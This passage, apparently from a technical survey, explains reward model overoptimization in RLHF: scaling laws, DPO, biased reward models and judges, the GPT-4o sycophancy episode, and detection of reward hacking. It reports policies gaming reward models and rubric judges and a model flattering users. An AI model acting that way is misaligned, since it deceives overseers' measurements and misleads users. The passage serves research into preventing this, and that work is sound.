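For reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the size of the proxy reward model, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. By the peak formula, a larger proxy therefore has a later and higher peak. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, so they interpret its decline as greater robustness on unfamiliar responses. They attribute the difference between α and the slope of the proxy score to regressional Goodhart.

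More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000. Below it, proxies of every size stayed close to chance, which corresponds to a loss of log 2, or 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the validation loss to 0.686, and four passes over the same 2,000 brought it to 0.684, whereas a single pass over 8,000 brought it to 0.655. More training steps on the same comparisons therefore could not replace new ones. Surprisingly, larger proxies did not cross the threshold much earlier. Gao and colleagues mention that other internal results at OpenAI contradicted this, so the figure of 2,000 may be peculiar to their setup.

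The researchers expected a larger policy to exploit the proxy faster, so they compared a 6-billion-parameter policy with the 1.2-billion one. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Two sizes are weak evidence about much larger policies. The researchers also thought all of these models were too weak to manipulate the reward deliberately, and they warn that the curves may not hold for models that can.

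### What the KL penalty did, and what KL can't compare

Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added penalties of various strengths, the proxy score at a given KL rose but the gold score stayed the same, so the gap between the two widened. The penalty only made training settle at a lower KL, much like stopping the run early. They caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

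Early stopping is still useful if one knows where to stop, but a KL limit found for one method does not carry over to another. PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it again. KL grows with the logarithm of n in best-of-n, while in PPO without a penalty, where each step starts from the policy the previous step produced, it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

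KL includes every change to the policy, whether or not it affects the reward. Suppose the starting policy opens 1% of its responses with "Hi" and the trained policy opens all of them that way. That change alone adds log 100, or 4.6 nats, of KL, as much as best-of-270, and it may not improve quality. In the heavy-tail example of the previous section, by contrast, 0.15 nats was enough to raise the average reward by more than 10.

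PPO and best-of-n look more alike on a plot of gold score against proxy score. At first, PPO needs a larger rise in proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but its gold score then peaks higher.

### How far a given number of comparisons goes

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, which Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias of MIT released in September 2026, proposes a joint law for the amount of data and the KL divergence.

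In their model, each of a large number of possible responses has an independent true reward, normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response suitable with probability p. A dataset compares M pairs, and a policy may use it to pick a suitable response, as long as its KL from the starting policy is at most K. The policy's average gain over μ then satisfies

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

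The proof bounds the gain twice. The first bound uses only the KL limit. The starting policy chooses without regard to reward, so for any positive t, the average of exp(t × (reward − μ)) under it is at most exp(t²σ²/2). A standard inequality limits what a change of distribution can do: the new average of any quantity f is at most the KL plus the logarithm of the old average of exp(f). Taking f to be t × (reward − μ) gives

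t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2.

Dividing by t and setting t = √(2K)/σ, which makes the right-hand side smallest, gives a gain of at most σ√(2K).

The second bound uses only the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the dataset contains no information about any others, so choosing a response outside the dataset gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than the best compared response that suits the prompt. On average, at most 2pM compared responses suit it. Let Z be the best one's excess reward, or zero if that is negative. Since exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of the corresponding exponentials for all the suitable compared responses, its average is at most (1 + 2pM) × exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and choosing t as before gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Both bounds hold, so the gain is at most their minimum.

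Aouad and colleagues also show that the bound can nearly be reached. Comparing every pair in a group of about √(2M) responses gives their full ranking, or most of it if the labels are noisy. When M and K are large, picking from the top of that ranking comes within a factor of about √2 of the bound.

They conclude that the KL budget should grow like log(pM). If p were 0.01, the data term would be 2.6 nats for 600 comparisons and 8.7 nats for 300,000, equivalent to best-of-n with about 34 and 16,000 samples. But p is a stylized measure of how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another, and nobody has measured it, so the law describes how a budget should grow but can't be used to set one.

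The law is also a ceiling that rises with K and then levels off, without ever declining. To show that the ceiling is nearly attainable, the proof uses a proxy equal to the expected true reward given the data. Raising the average of such a proxy always raises true reward by the same amount. Real reward models don't have this property, so the point where the gold score starts to fall still has to be measured.

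Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from the Llama family as the gold model. The proxies came from another family, Qwen3, and had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Training sets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. After training on each amount of data, the researchers applied best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples on 128 new prompts. They took the highest average gold score as the peak, which slightly overestimates it when measurements are noisy. They also replaced best-of-n with tilting, which reweights the same 8,192 responses according to the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective. In some runs, they added noise that changed about a third of the labels.

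For each setting, they fitted a straight line to the peaks of ten models against each of four functions of M. The table gives the share of variance explained (R²) in four of the ten settings.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | exact | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
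| 1.7B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | exact | tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The returns to data clearly diminish much faster than √M implies. It is much less clear whether √(log M) or log M is right. With the smallest proxy, log M fits slightly better on noisy labels, but a statistical test found no significant difference between the two forms on noisy or exact labels. The test favoured √(log M) for the larger proxies with exact labels. The paper's summary reports an R² of 97 to 99%, but this holds only for exact labels. With noisy labels, which are closer to human ones, R² was about 95 to 96%.

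Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, 500 times as many, raises √(log M) from 2.53 to 3.55, or about 40%. The gain in gold reward need not rise by the same percentage, because the fitted line has an intercept. But equal steps in √(log M) bring equal improvements in gold reward, so a second improvement of the same size would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. If the gain were instead linear in log M, it would take 150 million. Neither is a realistic amount of human labelling, but the eightfold difference shows how much a tiny difference in fit can matter in extrapolation.

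The numbers of prompts and training updates also grew with the number of comparisons. Every prompt contributed 300 pairs, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The proxies trained for a single pass in batches of 600 pairs, so the smallest dataset allowed one update and the largest 500. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the variety of prompts or from longer training. Gao and colleagues had tested the effect of longer training by repeating the same data, but Aouad and colleagues don't report a similar check.

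The theory's assumptions also differ from the experiment more than the good fit suggests. The theory assumes that data about one response don't help in judging another, but the evaluation used new prompts and responses, on which a proxy can help only by generalizing. The parameter p has to account for this difference. The experiment also reweighted 8,192 samples instead of training a policy. Reweighting that many samples can't move a policy by more than log 8,192, or about 9 nats, so the experiment doesn't test the joint law at the larger distances that reinforcement learning can reach.

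### Methods without a separate reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). It starts from the exact solution of the penalized objective, with β once more the price of KL. Taking logarithms of that solution and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β × log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

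The last term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula because the formula compares two responses to the same prompt. One can therefore replace the reward model's scores with the policy's log-ratios and train the policy on the usual comparison loss. The policy then also serves as an implicit reward model.

There is no fixed scorer here for a policy to exploit, and plain DPO trains on stored comparisons without sampling new responses. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether overoptimization still occurs under these conditions. They used the Reddit summarization task and three methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC) that differ in the loss they apply to the gap between the two log-ratios. IPO penalizes the squared distance from a target gap, and SLiC applies no penalty once the gap is wide enough. The researchers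 trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with seven values of β. In place of a gold reward, they used the rate at which GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL increased. Many runs did best a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data and got worse from there. They hadn't yet seen most of the comparisons when the decline began, so repeated exposure to the same examples can't explain it.

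The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimized almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimized less and showed little or no decline with IPO. Gao and colleagues found that policy size hardly mattered but reward model size mattered a great deal. The results are compatible because in DPO a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

Rafailov and colleagues then fitted the reinforcement learning formula to their win rates. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic in d, which Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, did about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data therefore support a rise and fall in √KL but are not enough to choose between the two formulas. Each win rate came from 256 prompts, so sampling error alone is about three percentage points.

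The implicit reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons is a poor safeguard against overoptimization. For DPO and SLiC, that accuracy had almost no relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate, but the win rate still declined.

Their explanation is that the DPO loss doesn't constrain the policy enough. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain two conflicting comparisons between the first and second. If the starting policy gives those two equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also does. The trained policy could give each a probability of one half, or give each one millionth and put nearly everything on the third response, which doesn't appear in the data. A KL penalty computed on the policy's own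 samples would increase with that shift if the third response had been unlikely at the start, but the DPO loss doesn't depend on the third response's probability.

Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so they leave the same kind of freedom. In a toy experiment, Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a tree of possible sequences with a single comparison. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data, though the results varied a lot between repetitions. This shows that the mechanism can operate, but it is unknown how much of the decline in the summarization models it explains.

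Generating fresh responses during training doesn't remove the decline. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories using an online form of DPO, in which the current policy writes two stories for each prompt and a language model picks the better one. They used a 32-billion-parameter gold model, trained on Reddit votes, to compare the resulting policies, and converted its choices into chess-style Elo ratings. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and a trained judge of the same size, the policy's rating climbed to 803 and then fell to a final 501. If the ratings follow the usual chess scale, the gold model would prefer the policy at its peak to the final one about 85% of the time. The final policy also rated below one trained for just as long with an untrained judge, which scored 542, although the trained judge had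 produced the higher peak.

### When the gold reward is itself a model

Almost all of these curves have a model's score on the vertical axis. The argument for this design is an analogy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats a small proxy imitating a large gold model as a simulation of a large proxy imitating people, whose preferences are even more complicated. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which studies repeatedly retrained reward models, similarly justifies its 7-billion-parameter gold model on the grounds that it is much larger than the proxies.

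The analogy fails when the gold model and the proxy share a mistake. If both overrate long answers, optimization makes the answers longer and both scores rise, while readers may already like them less, so the measured peak comes too late. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out the mismatch between the labels and what people want, and that correlations between reward models might keep the results from transferring. In their experiment, the gold model and the proxies shared the GPT-3 architecture. Raychev and colleagues used Qwen3 throughout. Aouad and colleagues took their gold model and proxies from different families, which probably reduces shared mistakes but can't rule them out.

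The riddle about the holes shows such a mistake. At 30,000 samples, the winning answer defined a pothole as a structural vulnerability that lets water in and damages vehicles. The gold model gave it 0.55, more than the 0.48 it had given "A sponge", so the change from the right answer to the wrong one appears as an improvement on the gold curve.

*AlpacaFarm* (2023), which built simulated annotators to replace paid ones, contains the most direct comparison with people. The researchers trained reward models on three kinds of labels and had the same kind of labeller judge each resulting policy. With crowdworkers, win rates rose and then fell as PPO ran longer or best-of-n drew more samples. The same happened with a pool of 13 simulated annotators whose labels the researchers flipped at random a quarter of the time. With a single GPT-4 prompt, win rates did not decline, even though its labels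 agreed with human majority votes about as often as an individual person's did.

Human judges preferred PPO to best-of-1,024, with win rates of 55% and 51%. Someone relying on that GPT-4 prompt would have concluded that best-of-1,024 clearly beats PPO and that more optimization is always better. The researchers suspect that inconsistent human labels make for worse reward models, which then fail sooner. Noise can't be the only cause, since the gold labels of Gao and colleagues had none and the decline appeared anyway. But the explanation suggests that a gold model with perfectly consistent labels could place the peak later than human labels would.

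Another way around the problem is to use a task with checkable answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applied best-of-n with several reward models to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found that accuracy rose and then fell as n grew. Accuracy here is the share of correct answers, so the decline cannot be an artifact of a gold model.

Together with the human results from *AlpacaFarm*, this makes it hard to dismiss the rise and fall as an artefact. The pattern isn't universal, though. With independent normal noise, true reward keeps rising, so the claim in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) that the pattern is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-n, can't hold for every imperfect proxy. Wahi describes the same analysis as covering four cases, depending on the conditions: steady improvement, a rise followed by a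 fall, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. A team with a new reward model can't assume that true reward will rise and then fall, and a curve that is still rising at the largest n tested may not have reached its peak.

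## Faults that reward models learn from human preferences

When the proxy reward differs from the true reward, a policy's responses become longer, more heavily formatted or more flattering than readers want. The reward model learns from human annotators' choices to favour these features.

### How a feature acquires a price

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) looked for such features in 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a public collection used to train many of the best open reward models. When only one answer used a list, annotators picked it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they picked it 54.4% of the time. Perhaps annotators liked lists, or perhaps the answers with lists were better in other ways. A reward model can separate the effect of lists from that of quality only if the data include enough good answers without lists and poor answers with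 them.

Suppose a reward model could detect only whether an answer contains a list. By the Bradley–Terry formula, its loss is lowest when a list adds log(0.655/0.345), or 0.64 points, to the reward. The exact solution of the penalized objective multiplies the odds of a list by exp(0.64/β), which is about 600 when β is 0.1. A policy that started with lists in half its answers would end up with lists in 99.8% of them, although annotators had picked the answer without a list about a third of the time. The same calculation for jargon adds 0.18 points to the reward and raises its use from 50% to 85%.

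Real reward models respond to many features at once, so Bharadwaj and colleagues built pairs of answers that differed mainly in one. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it, so both answers in each pair were rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Four reward models trained on Skywork disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. Across the five features, the correlation between a feature and the choices made averaged +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people, so the models tended to favour features that people mildly disliked.

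Lists were an exception. The reward models disagreed with the majority of people on only about 15% of those pairs, because people preferred the lists too. The models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, but disagreed with the majority on roughly 40% of the flattery pairs. Two fair coins land heads equally often and still disagree on 50% of flips, so a similar overall rate is weak evidence that a model favours flattery on the same pairs as people do.

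Another way to measure a feature's effect on the score is to delete it from a response and record how far the score drops. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, using 18,537 responses from policies that had already trained for 600 steps. Deleting the headers and bold type lowered the reward by 0.17 standard deviations, and deleting the list markers lowered it by 0.03. Deleting both lowered it by 0.49, more than twice the sum, so either kind of formatting alone earned most of the reward that the two earned together. An extra bullet point therefore earned these policies little reward, but their average response already had about 16 headers and bold phrases and 15 list markers.

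### Apologies and goblins

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy kept exploiting this until training collapsed. The paper gives no figures and doesn't trace the preference to particular comparisons. The preference may have come from comparisons in which a polite refusal beat a harmful answer, but this is a guess.

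RLOO, one of the two algorithms they used, shows how such a habit spreads. It computes a response's advantage as its reward minus the average reward of the other responses in its group. Suppose a group has eight equally good responses and an apology earns one extra point. If one response apologizes, its advantage is 1 and each of the others gets −1/7, so training makes apologies more likely. Once seven of the eight apologize, each apology has an advantage of only 1/7, but the remaining response gets −1. When all eight apologize, every advantage is zero, so the reward no longer pushes the policy towards or away from apologizing. If two apologies score higher than one, training then makes a second apology more likely in the same way.

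OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a better-documented case. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and it rose further with GPT-5.4. Investigators found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions. It used the word about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

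OpenAI then compared responses written during training that mentioned goblins or gremlins with responses to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for responses that mentioned the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't say whether this reward came from a model trained on comparisons or from a prompted judge, though either could have this fault.

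OpenAI had applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without it. Some of the model's outputs had also gone into later fine-tuning data, which carried the habit into new models. Deleting a faulty reward doesn't remove a habit that has spread through the data in this way. In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training, so the company added an instruction against goblins to its coding tool's prompt.

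### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, a change in rewards contributed to a more serious failure. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

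In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside other changes to memory and training data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

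A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a flattering answer loses 0.3 points on the main reward and gains 0.5 on user ratings. If ratings make up 20% of the total, flattery lowers the total by 0.14 points. If they make up 40%, flattery raises it by 0.02, and training increases flattery. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. Each of its changes had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI describes no experiment that separates their effects.

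OpenAI's tests before release didn't stop the update. The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response.

The user trial was a poor check on this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used for the new reward. If people rate flattery highly in the moment, both the reward and the trial favour it. A reward model that predicted the ratings perfectly would have had the same problem. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and will block a release over bad behaviour even when user trials look good.

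### Accuracy benchmarks and trained policies

Before training a policy on a reward model, developers usually test the reward model's accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it scores the better response higher. RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, measures this. But *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), which used a synthetic setting, found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the quality of the trained policy. Reward models with similar accuracy produced quite different policies. If apologies appear in 1% of the test pairs, a reward model that gets all of those pairs wrong can still score 99%, and a policy trained on it may learn to apologize everywhere.

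In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) asked which comparisons would make a better test. They tested 14 public reward models on mathematics problems, so that the share of correct answers could serve as the true reward. For each model, they ran best-of-n with up to 1,024 samples on 500 problems and fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula to the proxy and true reward curves. Their measure of overoptimization, γ, is the area between the two curves divided by the area under the true one, so it is zero when the curves coincide.

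Measuring γ takes more than 500,000 generated answers per reward model, so the researchers looked for a test that predicts it with less compute. They tried 16 tests, which varied in where the correct and wrong answers came from and how many of each the reward model had to compare. The table shows the share of variance in γ (r²) that five of these tests explain for two policies.

| Correct answers | Wrong answers | Comparison | r², MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | r², Llama3-8B |
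|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | GPT-4 without preference training | one pair | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Human solutions rewritten by GPT-4o | GPT-4 without preference training | one pair | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Human solutions rewritten by GPT-4o | One of several models | one pair | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o in three styles | GPT-4o in three styles | average of nine pairs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Three from several models | Three from several models | correct must beat every wrong one | 0.94 | 0.84 |

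The top row shows the design of RewardBench's mathematics section, which predicts almost nothing. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens and machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could do well or badly just because of length. Rewriting the human solutions improves prediction a little, and drawing the wrong answers from several models improves it much more. Changing the style of answers from a single model, as the benchmark RM-Bench does, is less effective.

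Kim and colleagues also report that γ predicts how well policies do, with an r² above 0.7 for PPO. The link with best-of-64 results on the same 500 problems is even closer, but it is weaker evidence because γ is computed from best-of-n on those problems. With only 14 reward models, an r² of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.9. Kim and colleagues also found that a test with a correlation of nearly 0.9 with γ predicted PPO results less well than another test (0.74 against 0.83), which they interpret as an example of Goodhart's law in benchmarks. With so few models, a difference that small could easily be chance.

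The evidence against accuracy is also less one-sided than the top row suggests. Wang and colleagues cite Frick and colleagues (2025), who compared several measures of reward models and found that accuracy on human preferences best predicted the results of training, though the best of several predictors can still be weak. Together, these results suggest that accuracy is informative when the test answers resemble what the policy will write, and nearly useless when the preferred answer can be identified by its length.

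### Reward variance

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Dividing every score by 100 leaves the ranking and the accuracy unchanged but makes the differences a hundred times smaller. Razin and colleagues (2025) address the slow training that results when an accurate reward model's scores vary too little across the policy's responses.

The reason lies in the gradient. If a policy has one adjustable parameter per response (its log-probability before normalization), raising the parameter for response y changes the expected reward at a rate of

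π(y) × (r(y) − average reward).

The squares of these rates add up to no more than the variance of the reward under the policy. If that variance is close to zero, the gradient is also close to zero, no matter how accurate the ranking is.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The policy gives the best one a probability of 0.001 and splits the rest equally between the other two. One reward model scores them 1, 0.01 and 0, which is the right order. Another scores them 0.9, 1 and 0, which puts the best response second. The gradient from the less accurate model is about 95 times as large, so the policy moves quickly from the worst response to the middle one, and true reward rises. The less accurate model therefore gives a higher true reward after a short run, but if training lasts long enough, the accurate model leads to the best response and the less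 accurate one leads to the middle response.

The variance depends on the policy as well as on the reward model. A reward model that separates the answers of many different systems may give nearly equal scores to all of one policy's answers, so no benchmark with a fixed set of answers can measure this variance. Huang and colleagues saw scores within a group become nearly identical late in training, as the responses grew more alike. GRPO partly compensates by dividing by the group's standard deviation. But if the remaining differences are mostly noise, the division amplifies that noise, and training reinforces responses more or less at random.

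### Forecasting the effect of an edit

A team that finds a fault usually changes the reward model and then has to run training again to see whether the change worked. Wang and colleagues tried to predict the outcome from samples of the current policy. A small training step multiplies each response's probability by about 1 + η × (r − average r), where η is the step size. The average of any feature f, such as length, therefore changes by η times the covariance of f and r. If an edit changes the reward by Δr, the feature should change, compared with training on the old reward, by about

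κ × the covariance of f and Δr among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts,

where κ depends on the step size and the number of steps. The calculation needs only a set of responses and their scores under both reward models. Wang and colleagues suggest about 16 responses per prompt.

They tested this on a policy with 1.7 billion parameters. They retrained its reward model in eight versions, each of which gave more or less reward for headers and bold type, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. A ninth version left these rewards unchanged as a control. They ran 200 steps with each version from each of six trained policies, for a total of 54 runs. They finalized their predictions before the first run.

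The covariance correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which its forecast had the same sign at every starting policy. It explained 82% of the size of the changes in headers, list markers and length, while a forecast based on the reward for each of the four features explained 50%. Nearly all of the difference came from length, for which the covariance explained 84% and the other forecast 7%. When headers received more reward, the longer responses that contained them also scored higher, and the forecast based on individual feature rewards did not account for this.

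The 82% figure partly reflects fitting, because the researchers estimated κ from the same runs. It also excludes, under a rule set in advance, two of the eight versions, in which 30% and 48% of responses grew to the maximum length. In a stricter test, the researchers kept κ fixed and replaced the reward model with one of three models trained on more data or built on a different base model. The forecast was correct for all seven stable directions and explained 66% of the changes.

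Forecasts of quality held only briefly. Wang and colleagues call the gap between proxy and gold reward "rent", and the same covariance, with rent in place of a feature, predicts which edits reduce it most. The predicted and observed rankings of six edits had a rank correlation of 0.94 over steps 20 to 30, but −0.77 by steps 160 to 200. A team that trusted a 30-step trial would therefore have ranked the edits in almost the reverse order. The reversal also appeared in a repetition with equal reward spreads and under GRPO. It did not appear with the three replacement models, but a ranking of three items is correct by chance one time in six.

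It is unclear why the ranking reverses. The policies moved furthest from their starting point after edits that lowered the reward for headers, and rent rose most where policies had moved furthest. In a follow-up experiment, policies again moved further when the reward for headers was lowered than when it was raised by the same amount, but gold reward didn't fall as policies moved further.

The covariance predicted rent much better than it predicted quality. Wang and colleagues used it to rank the effects of 13 earlier changes to the reward, whose results they already knew, and the correlations were 0.91 to 0.99 for rent but only 0.28 to 0.51 for gold reward. The two can differ because an edit can narrow the gap between proxy and gold reward by lowering the proxy score without improving the responses.

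Training can fall well short of the exact solution used above for lists and jargon. Under that solution, cutting β to a quarter should quadruple the effect of a small increase in a feature's reward. When Wang and colleagues cut β from 0.01 to 0.0025, the estimated final change in formatting less than doubled, from 3.9 to 7.4 elements. The 99.8% calculated for lists is therefore the objective's optimum, and a real run may stop well before reaching it.

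The method also can't forecast a behaviour that the starting policy doesn't show. The researchers sampled 3,200 responses from each starting policy. A phrase that appears once in 100,000 responses would probably be missing from all of them, so its measured covariance would be zero, however highly the new reward model scores it.

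## Language models as judges: rubric and score rewards

A reward model trained on comparisons has no written criteria, so researchers can discover its bias toward lists or flattery only by testing it. A rubric states the criteria, and a language model judge only has to check each response against them. Developers use rubrics to train models on medical advice, scientific explanation and other tasks where no program can check the answer. Written criteria make the reward easier to inspect, but a policy can still exploit the judge's mistakes and gaps in the rubric.

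### From a rubric to a training step

Each prompt has its own rubric, and every criterion in it has a weight. The policy writes several responses to the prompt. The judge reads each response alongside the rubric and gives every criterion a mark of 1 (met) or 0 (not met). Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this formula to turn the marks into a reward:

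reward = (weights of desirable features present + weights of undesirable features absent) / total weight.

Undesirable features have negative weights, but the formula uses only their absolute values, so the reward lies between 0 and 1. GRPO then compares this reward with those of the other responses to the same prompt.

Suppose someone asks how to store cooked rice. A short answer is to refrigerate it within an hour because bacterial spores survive cooking. A padded version puts the same advice under two headings and adds, "Storage time and proper reheating also matter."

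| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Padded answer, careful judge | Padded answer, lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says to refrigerate within an hour | +4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains that spores survive cooking | +3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Says how long rice keeps and how to reheat it | +2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Uses headings | +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives wrong advice | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward | | 0.75 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

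The padding adds no new information. It gains 0.08 from the careful judge because the rubric gives points for headings, and another 0.17 from the lenient judge, which gives credit for mentioning a topic even when the information is missing.

A false claim can score as well as padding. If an answer includes the claim that rice keeps for a month and needs reheating until it steams, it meets the third criterion as written. A judge that spots the error adds 2 for that criterion and withholds 2 for wrong advice, so the claim doesn't change the score. A judge that misses the error gives the answer full marks.

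Suppose GRPO samples seven short answers and one padded one. Under both the lenient judge and the careful judge, the padded answer's advantage is 2.65 and each short answer's is −0.38. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so when the responses differ in only one respect, a score gap of 0.08 affects the policy as much as a gap of 0.25.

### Adding a known bias to the judge

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (a different team from the one that forecast the effects of reward edits), write the judge's score as

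J = true reward + B + ε,

where B is the combined effect of the judge's biases and ε is noise. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when the average of B rises during training while average true reward stays level or falls. The lenient judge's extra 0.17 for the rice answer belongs to B.

Researchers can't apply this definition directly to an ordinary judge, because true reward is unobservable and B mixes many biases. Wang and colleagues therefore built CHERRL, an environment in which they add a bias they chose. One judge scores the response against the rubric. A second judge checks for a chosen feature and adds a bonus of 0.5 if it's present. The policy trains on the sum, while the researchers track the first judge's "clean" score separately. The clean score still contains that judge's own biases, so it's a kind of gold reward rather than the true reward.

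The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed output format. The researchers tested each one on instruction-following prompts from VerInstruct and medical questions from HealthBench. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO and used a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for both judges. In six of the eight settings, the total score kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. The researchers found no hacking with blessings on VerInstruct or the fixed format on HealthBench, which they attribute to those features being rare in those kinds of text.

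They dated the onset of hacking to the first step at which two measures had both passed their thresholds: the average gap between total and clean scores, and the share of high-scoring responses that contained the feature. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. Neither measure requires the clean score to fall, so the onset marks when the shortcut spread, whether or not quality had dropped.

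| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | blessings | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | fixed format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad responses during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means it was more common in bad ones. Hacking tended to start later in runs with a lower ratio, probably because ordinary training on quality makes a feature more common if good responses tend to have it and rarer if they don't. This pattern comes from only six runs, but it also held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

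Shortcuts usually spread quickly once the policy had found them, but the fixed format spread more slowly. Going from 20% to 30% of responses in that format took about 140 steps, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. When the researchers asked the starting policy to produce each feature, it produced the format in 66% of attempts and the others in at least 95%.

Hacking also lowered scores on other tests. On IFBench, which tests instruction following, the starting policy scored 31.7. Training without an added bias raised this to 33.3, but the three hacked policies scored between 23.7 and 27.3. On HealthBench, the score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 without an added bias and fell to 36.1 with the reward for self-praise. The policies rewarded for words and blessings scored 44.4 and 43.2, slightly above the starting score. *Correlated Proxies* defines hacking as requiring a loss relative to the base policy,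 so those two wouldn't count.

The team also built an agent that searches training logs for the onset of reward hacking. It receives the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the clean score. It compares early and late responses, proposes a shortcut, counts how often that shortcut appears, and narrows down the step at which it began to spread rapidly. The best version was off by a total of 120 steps over the six runs, with 82 of those from the slow-spreading format. General coding agents were off by 198 to 420 steps in total, and two monitors that read responses one step at a time missed the hacking in three runs. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't measure the false-alarm rate.

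### Errors by a weak judge

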